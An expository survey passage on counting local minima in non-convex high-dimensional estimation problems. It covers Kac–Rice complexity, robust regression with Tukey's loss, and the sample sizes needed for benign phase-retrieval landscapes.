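If the annealed complexity is negative, the minima being counted almost certainly do not exist. By Markov's inequality, the chance that there is at least one is no larger than their average number. With d = 1,000 and a complexity of −0.02, that average is e^(−20), or about 2 × 10^(−9).

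When the complexity is positive, the average may come from a few rare datasets with very many minima. For example, suppose d = 1,000 and a dataset has e^70 minima with probability e^(−50) and none otherwise. The average number of minima is e^20, about 485 million, so the complexity is +0.02. But the probability that a dataset has any minima is about 2 × 10^(−22).

The quenched complexity avoids this problem by averaging log M instead of M, so it describes a typical dataset. By Jensen's inequality, it never exceeds the annealed complexity, as *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019) notes for a problem that combines a noisy matrix with a noisy tensor. According to *Topological complexity of spiked random polynomials and finite-rank spherical integrals* (2023), in most models studied so far the number of critical points does not concentrate around its average, and the two complexities differ.

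To compute the quenched complexity, Ros and colleagues use the identity that (E[M^m] − 1)/m tends to E[log M] as m goes to zero. For a whole number m, E[M^m] is the expected number of ways to choose m critical points, allowing repeats, which can be computed by applying the Kac–Rice formula to m points at once. With several points, the gradients are correlated because the same noise produces all of them. The correlation depends on how close the points are, so the calculation includes the overlap between each pair and finds the value that dominates. The Hessians are also correlated, but their determinants can be treated as independent to leading order. Finally, the result is extended from whole numbers m to m = 0. The unproved steps are this extension and the assumption that all pairs have the same overlap.

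For the spiked tensor, the annealed and quenched complexities differ below λ_c at nonzero overlaps. At and above λ_c, the annealed calculation correctly locates the isolated minimum close to the signal. The annealed calculation fails for some related problems. With the noise of an order-4 tensor and the signal term −rq³/3, the deepest minimum becomes correlated with the signal at r ≈ 2.26, but exponentially many other minima surround it at similar overlaps until r = 3. Only the quenched calculation describes that region correctly.

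At the equator, the positive complexity does imply that false minima exist. Subag proved that when there is only noise, the number of critical points is typically close to its average. Ros and colleagues find that the typical number at the equator is also exponentially large, because the signal does not affect the landscape there to second order.

### Risks that are sums over data

In most learning problems the risk is an average over samples, and it is not Gaussian even if the data are. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, extended the count to such risks. Let the features x_i be standard Gaussian vectors, let the signal θ₀ and the guess θ have length 1, and write

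Rₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(u_i, w_i), with u_i = θ·x_i and w_i = θ₀·x_i.

The number u_i is the model's prediction before further processing, and w_i is the corresponding value for the signal. The loss ℓ may be, for example, half the squared difference between φ(u_i) and φ(w_i) for some smooth function φ. Its first and second derivatives with respect to u are ℓ′ and ℓ″.

**Conditioning on the predictions.** The part of x_i perpendicular to both θ and θ₀, called z_i, is Gaussian and independent of u_i and w_i. In these directions the gradient is (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(u_i, w_i) z_i, which is not Gaussian because the coefficients ℓ′(u_i, w_i) are also random. Fixing all the pairs (u_i, w_i) makes the coefficients constant, so the gradient becomes Gaussian. Its density at zero then has an explicit formula that depends on the pairs only through G, the average of ℓ′² over the data.

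**Treat the Hessian as a weighted covariance matrix.** For fixed pairs, the Hessian on the sphere is, up to changes in a few directions,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ″(u_i, w_i) z_i z_iᵀ − T·I,

where I is the identity matrix and T is the average of uℓ′. The first part is a sample covariance matrix in which each data point has the weight ℓ″. If all weights are 1, its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and lie between (1 − 1/√α)² and (1 + 1/√α)², or 0.25 and 2.25 for α = 4. With unequal and possibly negative weights there is no simple formula, but the distribution of the eigenvalues follows from an equation for one complex number at each point of the spectrum.

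**Probability of atypical predictions.** For a fixed guess with overlap q, the pairs (u_i, w_i) are independent draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian with correlation q. The counts above depend only on ν, the distribution of these pairs over the dataset. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that n draws look like ν is about e^(−nH(ν)), where the relative entropy H(ν) measures how far ν is from the Gaussian. If the predictions u_i had variance 1.5 instead of 1, H would be at least 0.047. For d = 1,000, the probability of this at a given guess is about 10^(−103) at α = 5 and about 10^(−205) at α = 10.

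Putting the factors together, the annealed complexity of critical points at overlap q is the largest value, over all distributions ν that satisfy one constraint, of

½(1 + log α) + ½ log(1 − q²) − ½ log G(ν) + D(ν) − αH(ν).

The constraint is that the gradient vanishes in the direction of the signal, which means that the average of ℓ′·(w − qu) under ν is zero. The terms correspond to those of the tensor problem:

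| Source of the factor | Hidden tensor | Sum over data |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | ½[1 + log(k − 1)] | ½(1 + log α) |
| Area of the sphere at overlap q | ½ log(1 − q²) | ½ log(1 − q²) |
| Density of the gradient at zero | −kλ²q^(2k−2)(1 − q²) | −½ log G(ν), with the constraint on ν |
| Determinant of the Hessian | Φ(t) | D(ν), the average of log\|eigenvalue\| |
| Probability of the observed values | −(x − λq^k)² | −αH(ν) |

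The last row shows how more data remove minima. At an overlap where the population risk slopes towards the signal, the Gaussian distribution violates the constraint, so the noise can cancel the slope only if ν is atypical. The penalty for this, αH(ν), grows in proportion to α, much faster than ½ log α. At an overlap where the population risk has no slope, such as the equator of the tensor problem, the Gaussian distribution satisfies the constraint with no penalty. Minima there survive or disappear depending on whether the population risk curves downwards towards the signal.

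The formula requires α > 1. With fewer samples than parameters, some guesses are perpendicular to every x_i, and the risk is constant along surfaces of such guesses. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli checked the formula on the average of u_i² without a signal. The critical points of this average are the eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix, 2d in all, and the formula correctly gives zero complexity.

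Most of the maximisation over all distributions can be done by hand. If one fixes the few averages that enter the other terms, the best ν is the Gaussian density multiplied by the exponential of a simple function with a small number of unknown coefficients. In their 2026 paper, Maillard and colleagues used this to reduce the problem, for any smooth loss of this form, to a few scalar unknowns that a computer can solve for. This reduction has not yet been proved rigorously.

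### Counting minima only

*Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2026) proves an upper bound on the number of local minima in a broader class of problems. The labels may be noisy, the risk may include a penalty on the parameters, and the model may depend on several projections of the data, as a two-layer network with a fixed number of hidden units does. The earlier proof assumed that the Hessian almost never has eigenvalues very close to zero, which is hard to verify. The new proof avoids this assumption by applying the Kac–Rice formula to a larger system, in which both the parameters and the n predictions are unknowns. The equations for a critical point of that system are Gaussian from the start, although their solutions lie on a curved surface. The proof requires Gaussian features and a loss with smooth derivatives, and it excludes parameters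 that are very large or nearly degenerate.

To count only minima, they admit only distributions ν for which the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues is not negative. The bound on the expected number of minima is exp(−nΦ), where Φ depends on ν and on the distribution μ of the parameters' entries. Rate trivialization holds when Φ is zero for exactly one pair (μ, ν) and positive for all others, because Markov's inequality then makes local minima with any other pair exponentially unlikely. The paper proves this for strictly convex losses. A strictly convex risk has at most one minimum, so this case tests whether the upper bound is tight enough. Montanari and Saeed apply the same bound to non-convex losses, including one for robust regression.

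The restriction on the bulk still admits some saddles, such as critical points with one negative eigenvalue outside the bulk. The points near the tensor's equator would also be admitted if one ignored the eigenvalue that the signal pushes out. Maillard and colleagues therefore added the requirement that the risk not curve downwards in the direction of the signal. In phase retrieval, where one observes only the squares of the projections, the bound stays positive at every finite α without this requirement but becomes negative at a finite α with it.

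## Robust regression: a threshold at a constant number of samples per parameter

Montanari and Saeed illustrate the counting bound with linear regression in which some responses are outliers. The responses are y_i = θ₀·x_i + w_i, where w_i is noise, and a guess θ leaves residuals r_i = y_i − θ·x_i. Least squares minimises the average of r²/2, so one residual of 10 counts as much as ten thousand residuals of 0.1. A few recording errors in the responses can therefore dominate the fit.

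### The Tukey loss

Tukey's loss stops growing at a cut-off c:

ℓ(r) = (c²/6) [1 − (1 − r²/c²)³] for |r| ≤ c, and ℓ(r) = c²/6 for |r| > c.

For c = 1, the slope up to the cut-off is r(1 − r²)² and the curvature is (1 − r²)(1 − 5r²). Both are zero beyond the cut-off.

| Residual r | Squared loss r²/2 | Tukey loss | Slope ℓ′ | Curvature ℓ″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
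| 0.447 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.775 | 0.30 | 0.156 | 0.12 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of the loss measures how strongly a data point influences the fit. Points with small residuals have almost the same influence as in least squares, influence peaks at a residual of 0.447, and points with residuals above 1 have none. But the curvature is negative between 0.447 and 1, so the loss is not convex.

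In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025) compared four losses, each with tuned settings, on Gaussian data contaminated with outliers. Tukey's loss gave a lower estimation error than least squares, the convex Huber loss (which grows linearly for large residuals) and the Cauchy loss (which grows logarithmically). Simulations agreed closely with the calculated errors.

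### When outliers agree with one another

In their experiments, Montanari and Saeed use noise that equals A or −A with probability 49% each, and 10A or −10A with probability 1% each. The signal has length 1 and c = 1. They describe the noise level by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 1 divided by the noise variance, or 1/(2.98A²). Most of their plots use a ratio of about 2.73, which makes A about 0.35 and the outliers about ±3.5.

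With one parameter and a feature that is randomly 1 or −1, this noise produces false minima that remain even with unlimited data. The population risk at distance δ from the signal is the average of ℓ(w − δ). It is 0.056 at the signal. At δ = 3.5, the 1% of points with w = 3.5 are fit exactly and all others lie beyond the cut-off, so the risk is 0.165, slightly below the 0.167 in the flat region around it.

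Gaussian features remove these minima. Moving θ a distance δ from the signal now changes the residual by δZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian that differs from sample to sample, so no single move fits all the outliers. Integration by parts gives the slope of the population risk at distance δ as δ·m(δ), where

m(δ) = E[ℓ″(δZ − w)]

is the average curvature. For the four-valued noise, m is about 0.33 at the signal, 0.15 at distance 0.5, 0.043 at distance 1 and 0.0005 at distance 5. It is positive at every distance, so the population risk rises all the way out, even though the loss is not convex.

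Mei and colleagues extended their d log d guarantee to robust regression, for smooth losses with bounded slope and the same kinds of features as in classification. Because the features need not be Gaussian, the noise must meet a stricter condition. It must be symmetric, and the average slope E[ℓ′(z + w)] must be positive for every shift z > 0. Noise meets this condition if its density is positive everywhere and decreases away from zero. The four-valued noise does not, because at a shift of 3.3 only the outliers are within the cut-off, and they pull the estimate away from the signal.

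### The theorem

Montanari and Saeed's theorem covers Gaussian features and smooth losses, with n and d growing at a fixed ratio α. It describes the local minima within a distance D of the signal, for any D chosen in advance.

Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable for Tukey's loss, because far enough from the signal in almost any direction, every residual exceeds the cut-off and the risk is constant at c²/6. For a thousand samples, this typically happens at distances of around a thousand. Every point there has zero gradient and no direction of descent. The theorem therefore also requires the average of ℓ′(r)² over the data to exceed a threshold a². Montanari and Saeed show that for Tukey's loss, all minima within distance D satisfy this condition once α is large enough, provided that some of the noise has absolute value strictly between 0 and c.

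Let L be the largest absolute value of the curvature ℓ″, which is 1 for Tukey's loss. The theorem holds for every α above a constant that satisfies

α > (9L²/m(δ)²) · log(4eδ²L²α²/a²)

for all δ between a/(2L) and D. Rate trivialization then holds in the region. The shared statistics of the local minima, including estimation error and training loss, solve a pair of equations given below, which the theorem assumes to have only one solution. If there are several solutions, every local minimum must be close to one of them.

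The right-hand side does not contain d. As in the general count, a critical point at distance δ requires atypical predictions. The average of ℓ′ times the change in the prediction must be zero there, but with Gaussian predictions it would be δ²m(δ). By an inequality due to Talagrand, a discrepancy this large requires a relative entropy of at least m(δ)²/(18L²), so the probability at any one point is at most about exp(−n·m(δ)²/(18L²)). The remaining factors of the Kac–Rice formula contribute at most exp((d/2)·log(4eδ²L²α²/a²)). Both exponents are proportional to d when α is fixed, and the first is larger in magnitude when α is large. No log d appears because the Kac–Rice formula does not use a grid.

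This comparison covers points whose distance from the signal is large relative to the typical size of the slopes ℓ′. For closer points, Montanari and Saeed rewrite the exponent as a sum of relative entropies. This sum is never negative and is zero only at a solution of the equations.

The constant is very loose. For the four-valued noise with D = 1 and a = 0.1, the condition requires about 150,000 samples per parameter. At larger distances, m(δ) falls as 1/δ³, so the requirement grows roughly as D⁶.

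The counting argument limits where minima can be but does not show that any exist. Montanari and Saeed prove separately that at least one exists when α is large. The risk is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius D around the signal than at the signal, so the lowest point in the ball lies strictly inside it and is therefore a local minimum.

### The equations for the error

The predicted estimation error δ comes from two equations that also involve s, the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimum, divided by n. The number s measures how far one data point can move the prediction made for that point.

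Suppose we leave out one sample, fit the others and then look at the residual z on the missing sample. It consists of the noise w and a Gaussian error of standard deviation δ. Putting the sample back pulls the fit towards it, and the residual changes from z to the value r that minimises

(r − z)²/(2s) + ℓ(r).

The proximal operator of the loss maps z to the minimiser r, which satisfies r + sℓ′(r) = z. With c = 1 and s = 0.5, a residual of 0.60 shrinks to 0.46, while a residual of 1.5 is unchanged because it lies on the flat part of the loss.

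The two equations are averages over z:

δ² = αs² E[ℓ′(r)²]

1/(αs) = E[ℓ″(r)/(1 + sℓ″(r))].

For the squared loss, ℓ″ = 1 and the equations can be solved by hand. The solution is s = 1/(α − 1) and δ² = Var(w)/(α − 1), the known error of least squares in high dimension. At α = 5 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.73, the error is about 0.30. For Tukey's loss, Montanari and Saeed start from a guess for δ and s and update both until they stop changing.

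Similar equations were already known for convex regression, but according to Asgari and colleagues, the older methods do not easily extend to all the local minima of a non-convex risk. Approximate message passing, a family of iterative algorithms with exactly predictable behaviour, reaches only some of the minima. Gaussian comparison inequalities give matching upper and lower bounds only for convex problems. Leave-one-out proofs need the minimiser to change little when one sample is removed, which is hard to guarantee without convexity.

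### The stability condition

A solution of the two equations must also satisfy

α E[(sℓ″(r)/(1 + sℓ″(r)))²] < 1.

This inequality keeps the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues above zero. Define

G(s) = 1/(αs) − E[ℓ″(r)/(1 + sℓ″(r))],

with the distribution of r held fixed. The lower edge of the eigenvalue distribution is minus the lowest value of G over the allowed range of s. The second equation for the error says that G is zero at the solution. The stability condition says that G is still decreasing there. G must then become negative further on, which puts the edge above zero. If G stops decreasing exactly at the solution, its lowest value is zero and so is the edge.

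For least squares, the left-hand side of the stability condition is 1/α, so the condition holds whenever there are more samples than parameters. For Tukey's loss, it can fail at larger α because of residuals between 0.447 and 1. If s = 0.8, a point with residual 0.775 contributes 3.2 to the average, 16 times as much as a point with residual zero. With less noise, fewer points fall in this range and the problem behaves more like least squares.

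Physicists call this inequality the replicon condition, and their simplest formulas for disordered systems stop being valid when it fails. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that if it holds and the proximal operators do not jump, the same kind of equations gives the risk and estimation error of the global minimum. They use a Gaussian comparison inequality to derive a lower bound on the risk, then show that the bound is reached by running approximate message passing from a start that already contains information about the signal. The proof requires a loss that grows without limit, so they add a small cubic term to Tukey's loss beyond the cut-off. The result covers only the global minimum and does not establish what other local minima exist.

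The requirement on the proximal operator limits how non-convex the loss can be. For Tukey's loss with c = 1, the lowest curvature is −0.8, so the function that defines r has a single minimum for every z if s is below 1/0.8 = 1.25. For larger s, a tiny change in z can make r jump from a value where the point still influences the fit to one where it has almost no influence. Liu, Adhikari and Pandit (2026), in *Precise Asymptotics of Non-Convex M-Estimators*, extend the analysis to such jumps. They study a version of message passing whose fixed points are critical points of the risk. At each step, the algorithm uses a correction term based on the average derivative of the proximal operator, which misses the jumps. They estimate the jumps' contribution from the data and prove that the corrected algorithm follows a predictable path. Applications include the Cauchy loss. Their theorem describes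 the algorithm's iterates and does not give the number of minima.

### The conjectured threshold

The theorem establishes trivialization for large α. Montanari and Saeed conjecture that the exact threshold is the smallest α at which the two equations have a stable solution. This threshold depends on the noise and is about 5 at the signal-to-noise ratio of 2.73. As α decreases towards 5, the left-hand side of the stability condition rises to 1, and below 5 their iteration finds no stable solution. The bound on the number of minima also changes near α = 5. Above 5, its exponent is zero at one distance from the signal and negative at nearby distances.

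They tested the conjecture with gradient descent. Each run started at a random point on the unit sphere and stopped when the length of the gradient fell to 10⁻⁹. Each step used the largest of the step sizes 1, 0.1, …, 0.00001 that lowered the risk.

For many combinations of α and noise level, they generated 30 datasets with d = 200 and ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each. They recorded the largest distance between any two end points and the number of distinct end points. Different starts ended in different minima below the threshold and at the same point above it. The change occurred close to the predicted curve.

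In a second test, they used d = 1,000 and one dataset for each of α = 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 5, with 50 starts per dataset. The end points became more alike as α increased and coincided as α approached 5.

Runs that end at the same point do not prove that there is only one minimum. A false minimum that attracts fewer than one start in a thousand could easily go unnoticed in 900 runs, and gradient descent can systematically avoid some minima. As a separate test, Montanari and Saeed computed all the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end point of gradient descent, with n = 10,000 and 50 trials per value of α. The smallest eigenvalue came very close to zero as α decreased to 5, as predicted. The theory does not exclude a small number of eigenvalues below the predicted edge, though Montanari and Saeed do not expect any when α is above the threshold.

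These experiments also provide some evidence against a log d factor in the threshold. The Hessian test at α = 5 uses d = 2,000. If the threshold were proportional to log d, a threshold of 5 at d = 200 would rise to about 7.2 at d = 2,000.

Finally, they compared the predicted estimation error and training loss with averages over 100 runs at d = 500. Above the threshold, the predictions come from the two equations. Below it, the predictions come from the exponent of the expected number of minima and are only approximate, because rare datasets with very many minima dominate that expected number.

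### Far from the signal

For any fixed α, false minima may remain at large distances. At δ = 5, the population risk has a slope of about 0.0024 for the four-valued noise. At α = 5, the sampling noise in the gradient has a length of about 0.034, 14 times the slope, so it can cancel the slope. The two become equal only at about 1,000 samples per parameter. The exponent calculated by Montanari and Saeed also allows exponentially many minima beyond some distance, even for large α. Since it is an upper bound on an average, it does not prove that a typical dataset has them.

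The gradient descent experiments provide little evidence about this region, because all the runs started fairly close to the signal. They started at random points on the unit sphere, which are about 1.4 away from a signal of length 1.

Any minima far out would have a clearly higher training loss than the good one. When Montanari and Saeed count only minima whose training loss is at most slightly above the predicted value, the expected number is exponentially small except at the predicted distance. Someone who runs gradient descent from several distant starts can therefore recognise a bad end point by its training loss, without knowing the signal.

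## Phase retrieval with smooth losses: how many samples remove the false minima

The non-convexity in phase retrieval comes from the data, whereas Tukey's loss is non-convex by choice and could be replaced with a convex one. Light detectors in X-ray crystallography, microscopy and astronomy record the intensity of a wave but lose its phase, so one has to reconstruct the object from intensities alone. Most of the theory uses real numbers, so only a sign is missing. Each sample consists of a vector x_i with standard Gaussian entries and the label (θ₀·x_i)², where θ₀ is the signal. For example, projections of 2 and −2 both give the label 4. If one knew the signs, d samples would determine θ₀ through linear equations. Without them, θ₀ and −θ₀ produce the same labels, so the goal is to recover θ₀ up to its sign.

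### The quartic loss

The usual risk is the squared error of the labels,

Rₙ(θ) = (1/4n) Σᵢ [(θ·x_i)² − (θ₀·x_i)²]².

It is a polynomial of degree four in θ, hence the name quartic loss. For a signal of length 1, the population risk is

R(θ) = ¼ [3‖θ‖⁴ + 3 − 2‖θ‖² − 4(θ·θ₀)²].

| Critical points of R | Value of R | Eigenvalues of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.75 | −3 along the signal, −1 in all other directions |
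| θ perpendicular to θ₀, with length 0.577 | 0.67 | −2 along the signal, 2 along θ, 0 in all other directions |
| θ = θ₀ and θ = −θ₀ | 0 | 6 along the signal, 2 in all other directions |

The population landscape is therefore trivial. The general comparison theorem of Li and colleagues extends this result to the empirical risk but requires about d² samples. Proofs specific to phase retrieval require far fewer.

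### From d log³ d to d log d

Sun, Qu and Wright (2016) proved in *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* that the quartic risk has no spurious minimum if n is at least a constant times d log³ d. The factor log³ d is about 330 for a thousand parameters and 2,600 for a million. Their proof divides the space into regions where the risk has a direction of negative curvature, a large gradient, or positive curvature around a solution. A few large measurements can make the gradient much larger than expected but not much smaller, so they do not create false minima far from the solutions and the saddles.

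Sun, Qu and Wright conjectured that d log d samples, or even a constant times d, would be enough. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved the d log d version in *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval*. Most of their proof needs only a constant ratio n/d.

For a guess θ with direction θ̂ = θ/‖θ‖, define three averages over the data:

- A, the average of (θ̂·x_i)⁴
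- B, the average of (θ̂·x_i)²(θ₀·x_i)²
- S, the average of (θ₀·x_i)⁴

At a nonzero critical point, the gradient has no component along θ, which gives ‖θ‖²A = B. The curvature of the risk in the direction of the signal is 3‖θ‖²B − S, which then equals (3B² − AS)/A. With unlimited data, A and S are 3 and B is 1 + 2q², where q is the overlap. The curvature is therefore negative when 3(1 + 2q²)² < 9, or |q| < 0.605, so no critical point with an overlap in this range can be a minimum.

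With finite data, a few large measurements can make A much larger than 3. This makes the curvature more negative, because B² grows much more slowly than A. A value of A well below 3 would be a problem, but it would require unusually many small measurements. A constant number of samples per parameter is enough to rule this out for all directions θ̂ at once.

Cai and colleagues show that when the overlap is at least 0.5 in absolute value, the gradient is never zero outside two small balls around θ₀ and −θ₀. A constant ratio is again enough. They need the logarithm only to prove that the risk is strongly convex inside the balls. So at a large enough constant ratio, any false minimum must lie close to θ₀ or −θ₀.

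The d log d bound is still the best proved for this loss. McRae (2026) obtains the same bound by a different argument in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization* and describes the optimal number of samples as an open question. Cai, Jin and colleagues (September 2026) also give d log d as the known result in *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval*, which mainly concerns measurements made through random masks.

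### How one measurement destroys convexity

The Hessian of the quartic risk is

(1/n) Σᵢ [3(θ·x_i)² − (θ₀·x_i)²] x_i x_iᵀ.

At θ = θ₀ the bracket equals 2(θ₀·x_i)², which is never negative. *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2023) proves that a constant ratio of samples to dimension keeps all eigenvalues at θ₀ above a positive constant. A short distance from θ₀, a single measurement can make the curvature negative.

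Among n standard Gaussian numbers θ₀·x_i, the largest has a square of about 2 log n. Let x be the measurement vector with the largest projection, and write m for θ₀·x. Now move θ away from θ₀ in the direction −x until θ·x = 0. Since x has length of about √d, the distance is only m/√d, or about 0.05 for d = 10,000 and n = 50,000. At that point, the bracket for this measurement is −m². Its contribution to the curvature along x is

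−m²‖x‖²/n ≈ −2d(log n)/n = −2(log n)/α.

The other measurements together contribute about 2. The curvature along x is therefore about 2 − 2(log n)/α, which is negative when α is below log n. In the example, α is 5 and log n is 10.8, so the curvature is about −2.3. If n grows more slowly than d log d, the curvature tends to minus infinity.

Liu and colleagues prove this for the smallest eigenvalue in a shrinking ball around the signal. The proof is difficult because the choice of x depends on all the data, so the remaining measurements are not exactly independent of it. They also prove that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at almost any fixed point near the signal once d is large enough, but the required d can be enormous. At α = 2 and a distance of 0.1 from the line through the signal, their bound on d contains a factor e^(200C) for some constant C.

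The experiments used an optimiser to search for the lowest curvature within 0.1 of the signal, at α = 2 and α = 5. The lowest value found decreased as d grew, and at α = 5 it became negative when d exceeded about 10,000. The search can miss the point of lowest curvature, so convexity may fail at smaller d.

The same measurement limits McRae's proof, which requires the largest eigenvalue of the average of (θ₀·x_i)² x_i x_iᵀ to be below 4. This eigenvalue is 3 with unlimited data, but with finite data it is at least about 1 + 2(log n)/α, so the proof can only work when α is above roughly two thirds of log n.

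### Why non-convexity need not create a minimum

A risk can curve downwards and still rise, in which case it has no minimum there. A rough calculation along the line from θ₀ in the direction −x shows when this happens. Let s measure the position on the line, so that θ·x = (1 − s)m. At s = 0, θ is the signal. At s = 1 the projection is zero, and at s = 2 it is −m, which gives the correct label with the wrong sign. If we replace all the other measurements by their average effect, the risk on the line is

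(m²/d) · [s² + (κ/4) s²(2 − s)²], with κ = m²/α ≈ 2(log n)/α.

The term s² comes from the other measurements and pulls θ back to the signal. The second term is the loss on x itself. It is zero at s = 0 and s = 2, with a barrier in between.

The slope of the risk is proportional to s[2 + κ(1 − s)(2 − s)]. The product (1 − s)(2 − s) has its minimum of −¼ at s = 1.5, so the slope is positive for every s > 0 when κ is below 8. But the curvature at s = 1 is proportional to 2 − κ, which is negative when κ exceeds 2. In terms of the sample ratio α, the risk stops being convex when α drops below log n, but a second dip appears only when α drops below (log n)/4. With 100,000 samples, these thresholds are 11.5 and 2.9. Between them, the risk is not convex, but it still increases along the whole line.

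When α is below (log n)/4, the second dip is a false minimum in this approximation, because the risk curves upwards in all other directions. For any fixed α, log n exceeds 4α once d is large enough, which suggests that the quartic risk then has false minima and that removing all of them takes on the order of d log d samples. This calculation is not a proof, and the factor 4 is unreliable at small α, where the other measurements differ a lot from their average.

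Liu and colleagues use the point s = 1.5 to show that with fewer than order d log d samples, there are points near the signal θ₀ where the risk falls as one moves away from it. This rules out the usual proof that gradient descent converges exactly to θ₀, which requires every step to point at least partly towards θ₀, but it does not prove that a false minimum exists.

They also show that any such minima would be harmless for estimation. The risk rises away from the signal wherever its gradient has a positive component along θ − θ₀. A measurement contributes negatively to this component only if θ·x_i and θ₀·x_i have opposite signs, and then by at most about 0.62(θ₀·x_i)⁴/n, however far θ moves. Measurements with |θ₀·x_i| above some t are rare, so their total negative contribution is at most of order t³e^(−t²/2). The remaining measurements contribute at least a constant times ‖θ − θ₀‖² if n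 is at least a constant times t²d. The risk therefore rises away from the signal throughout a ring around it whose squared inner radius is of order t³e^(−t²/2).

Together with the first two parts of the proof by Cai and colleagues, this means that when α is a large constant, every local minimum lies very close to θ₀ or −θ₀, at a distance that shrinks exponentially as α grows. In the calculation above, with a million parameters and α = 3, the false minimum is about 0.009 from the signal and has an overlap with it of more than 0.9999.

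### The dispute over a constant ratio

In 2020, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used simulations and non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to argue that a constant number of samples per parameter is enough. Liu and colleagues quote the paper's figure as 13.8 and describe it as a prediction for gradient descent from a random start. McRae cites the same paper as evidence for a different claim, that the landscape itself becomes trivial at a constant ratio. Maillard and colleagues cite it for the finding that gradient descent can succeed while exponentially many minima remain. On that reading, 13.8 is not the predicted ratio at which the minima disappear.

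In *The global landscape of phase retrieval II* (2021), Cai, Huang and colleagues write that results requiring on the order of d log d samples "seem to be optimal" for this kind of loss because of the large fourth powers. Cai, Jin and colleagues write that the landscape at a constant ratio of samples to dimension "seems unfavorable", citing the loss of convexity. Neither paper proves that false minima exist.

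The two positions are compatible if the remaining false minima are few and very close to the signal. Gradient descent could then reach an overlap of almost 1 at a constant ratio, while a strictly trivial landscape would still require d log d samples. Complexity calculations would miss these minima because they detect minima only when their number grows exponentially with d. Simulations would rarely find them either, because at moderate ratios these minima appear only in very high dimensions. At α = 13.8, for example, the rough condition log n > 4α would require about 10^24 samples.

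### Losses that need only a constant ratio

The logarithm comes from the loss, which gives a measurement with a large label a very large influence. The 2021 paper by Cai and colleagues removes it by dividing the squared error by a quantity that grows with the label. They study three such quotient losses. With u = θ·x_i and w = θ₀·x_i, they are

1. (u² − w²)² / w²
2. (u² − w²)² / (β‖θ‖² + w²)
3. (u² − w²)² / (‖θ‖² + β₁u² + β₂w²)

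where β, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. For each loss, they prove that the landscape is trivial if n is at least a constant times d, with a failure probability that is exponentially small in n. They do not give the value of the constant. The result assumes exact labels, Gaussian measurements and a signal chosen independently of them.

The second derivative of the first loss with respect to u is 12u²/w² − 4, which is never below −4. For the quartic loss it is 3u² − w², which has no lower bound. With the first loss, one measurement can therefore lower the curvature along its own direction by at most about 4/α, without a factor of log n. In the calculation on the line for the first loss, m² cancels and κ becomes 1/α. A second dip would require α < 1/8, which is too few samples to determine the signal anyway.

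The proof for the first loss divides the space by the length and direction of θ:

- If ‖θ‖² is more than slightly above 1, the risk increases with the length of θ, so there is no critical point.
- If ‖θ‖ is at most 1/3, the curvature along the signal is negative. It is about 4(3‖θ‖² − 1), which is at most −8/3.
- For lengths in between and directions away from ±θ₀, a critical point must satisfy ‖θ‖² = (average of (θ̂·x_i)²) / (average of (θ̂·x_i)⁴/(θ₀·x_i)²). The numerator is close to 1. Some measurements have a projection θ₀·x_i very close to zero, and they make the denominator large. With enough samples per parameter it exceeds 100, so ‖θ‖² would have to be below 1/50. But such a short θ is in the region with negative curvature.
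- Near θ₀ and −θ₀, the risk is strongly convex.

The third step works because the expected value of the denominator is infinite. For the same reason, the population risk of this loss is infinite at every θ that is not a multiple of θ₀. The empirical landscape is therefore trivial even though there is no finite population landscape to compare it with.

Dividing by the label also means that a small error in a label close to zero would produce a very large loss, and the theorem does not cover noisy labels. The constant β in the second loss limits this effect. However, Cai and colleagues prove only a restricted form of convexity for the second loss near the solutions, while the first and third are strongly convex there.

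A companion paper by the same group treats perturbed amplitude models, which smooth the squared difference between |θ·x_i| and |θ₀·x_i| to remove its corner at θ·x_i = 0. According to McRae, this and related losses also have trivial landscapes at a constant ratio. McRae also proves that the quartic loss has a trivial landscape at a constant ratio if one adds parameters by searching over matrices with on the order of log d columns instead of single vectors.

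### A number for the quotient loss

The theorems of Cai and colleagues establish that a constant is enough but do not say whether it is 5 or 5,000. Maillard and colleagues calculate a value for the loss

(u² − w²)² / (a + w²), with a = 0.01,

where θ is restricted to the unit sphere. This is the second quotient loss with β = a, since ‖θ‖ is 1. They apply the Kac–Rice formula to count critical points at each overlap q in the limit of large d.

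False minima on the sphere are most numerous at the equator, q = 0. By symmetry, the population risk has no slope there. Its curvature is zero in every direction along the sphere except towards the signal, where it is about −129 for a = 0.01. Sampling noise therefore determines the curvature in almost all directions and creates many critical points at which nearly all the curvatures are non-negative.

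The general bound on the number of minima includes these points, so it stays positive here at every finite α. At large α, most of them are saddles with a direction of descent towards the signal. Maillard and colleagues excluded these saddles by adding the condition that the curvature towards the signal must not be negative.

This condition holds only if the noise cancels the strong downward curvature of the population risk, which requires the predictions θ·x_i to have an unusual joint distribution with the true projections θ₀·x_i. At the predicted minima, |θ·x_i| is close to |θ₀·x_i| for most samples even though θ has no overlap with the signal. This becomes exponentially less likely with more samples.

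The added condition starts to reduce the count at α ≈ 7.0. The complexity of the remaining points reaches zero at α ≈ 7.49, above which their expected number is exponentially small. At α = 6.5 the complexity is already only about 0.007, which corresponds to about 1,100 points for a thousand parameters. Larger values of a give higher thresholds.

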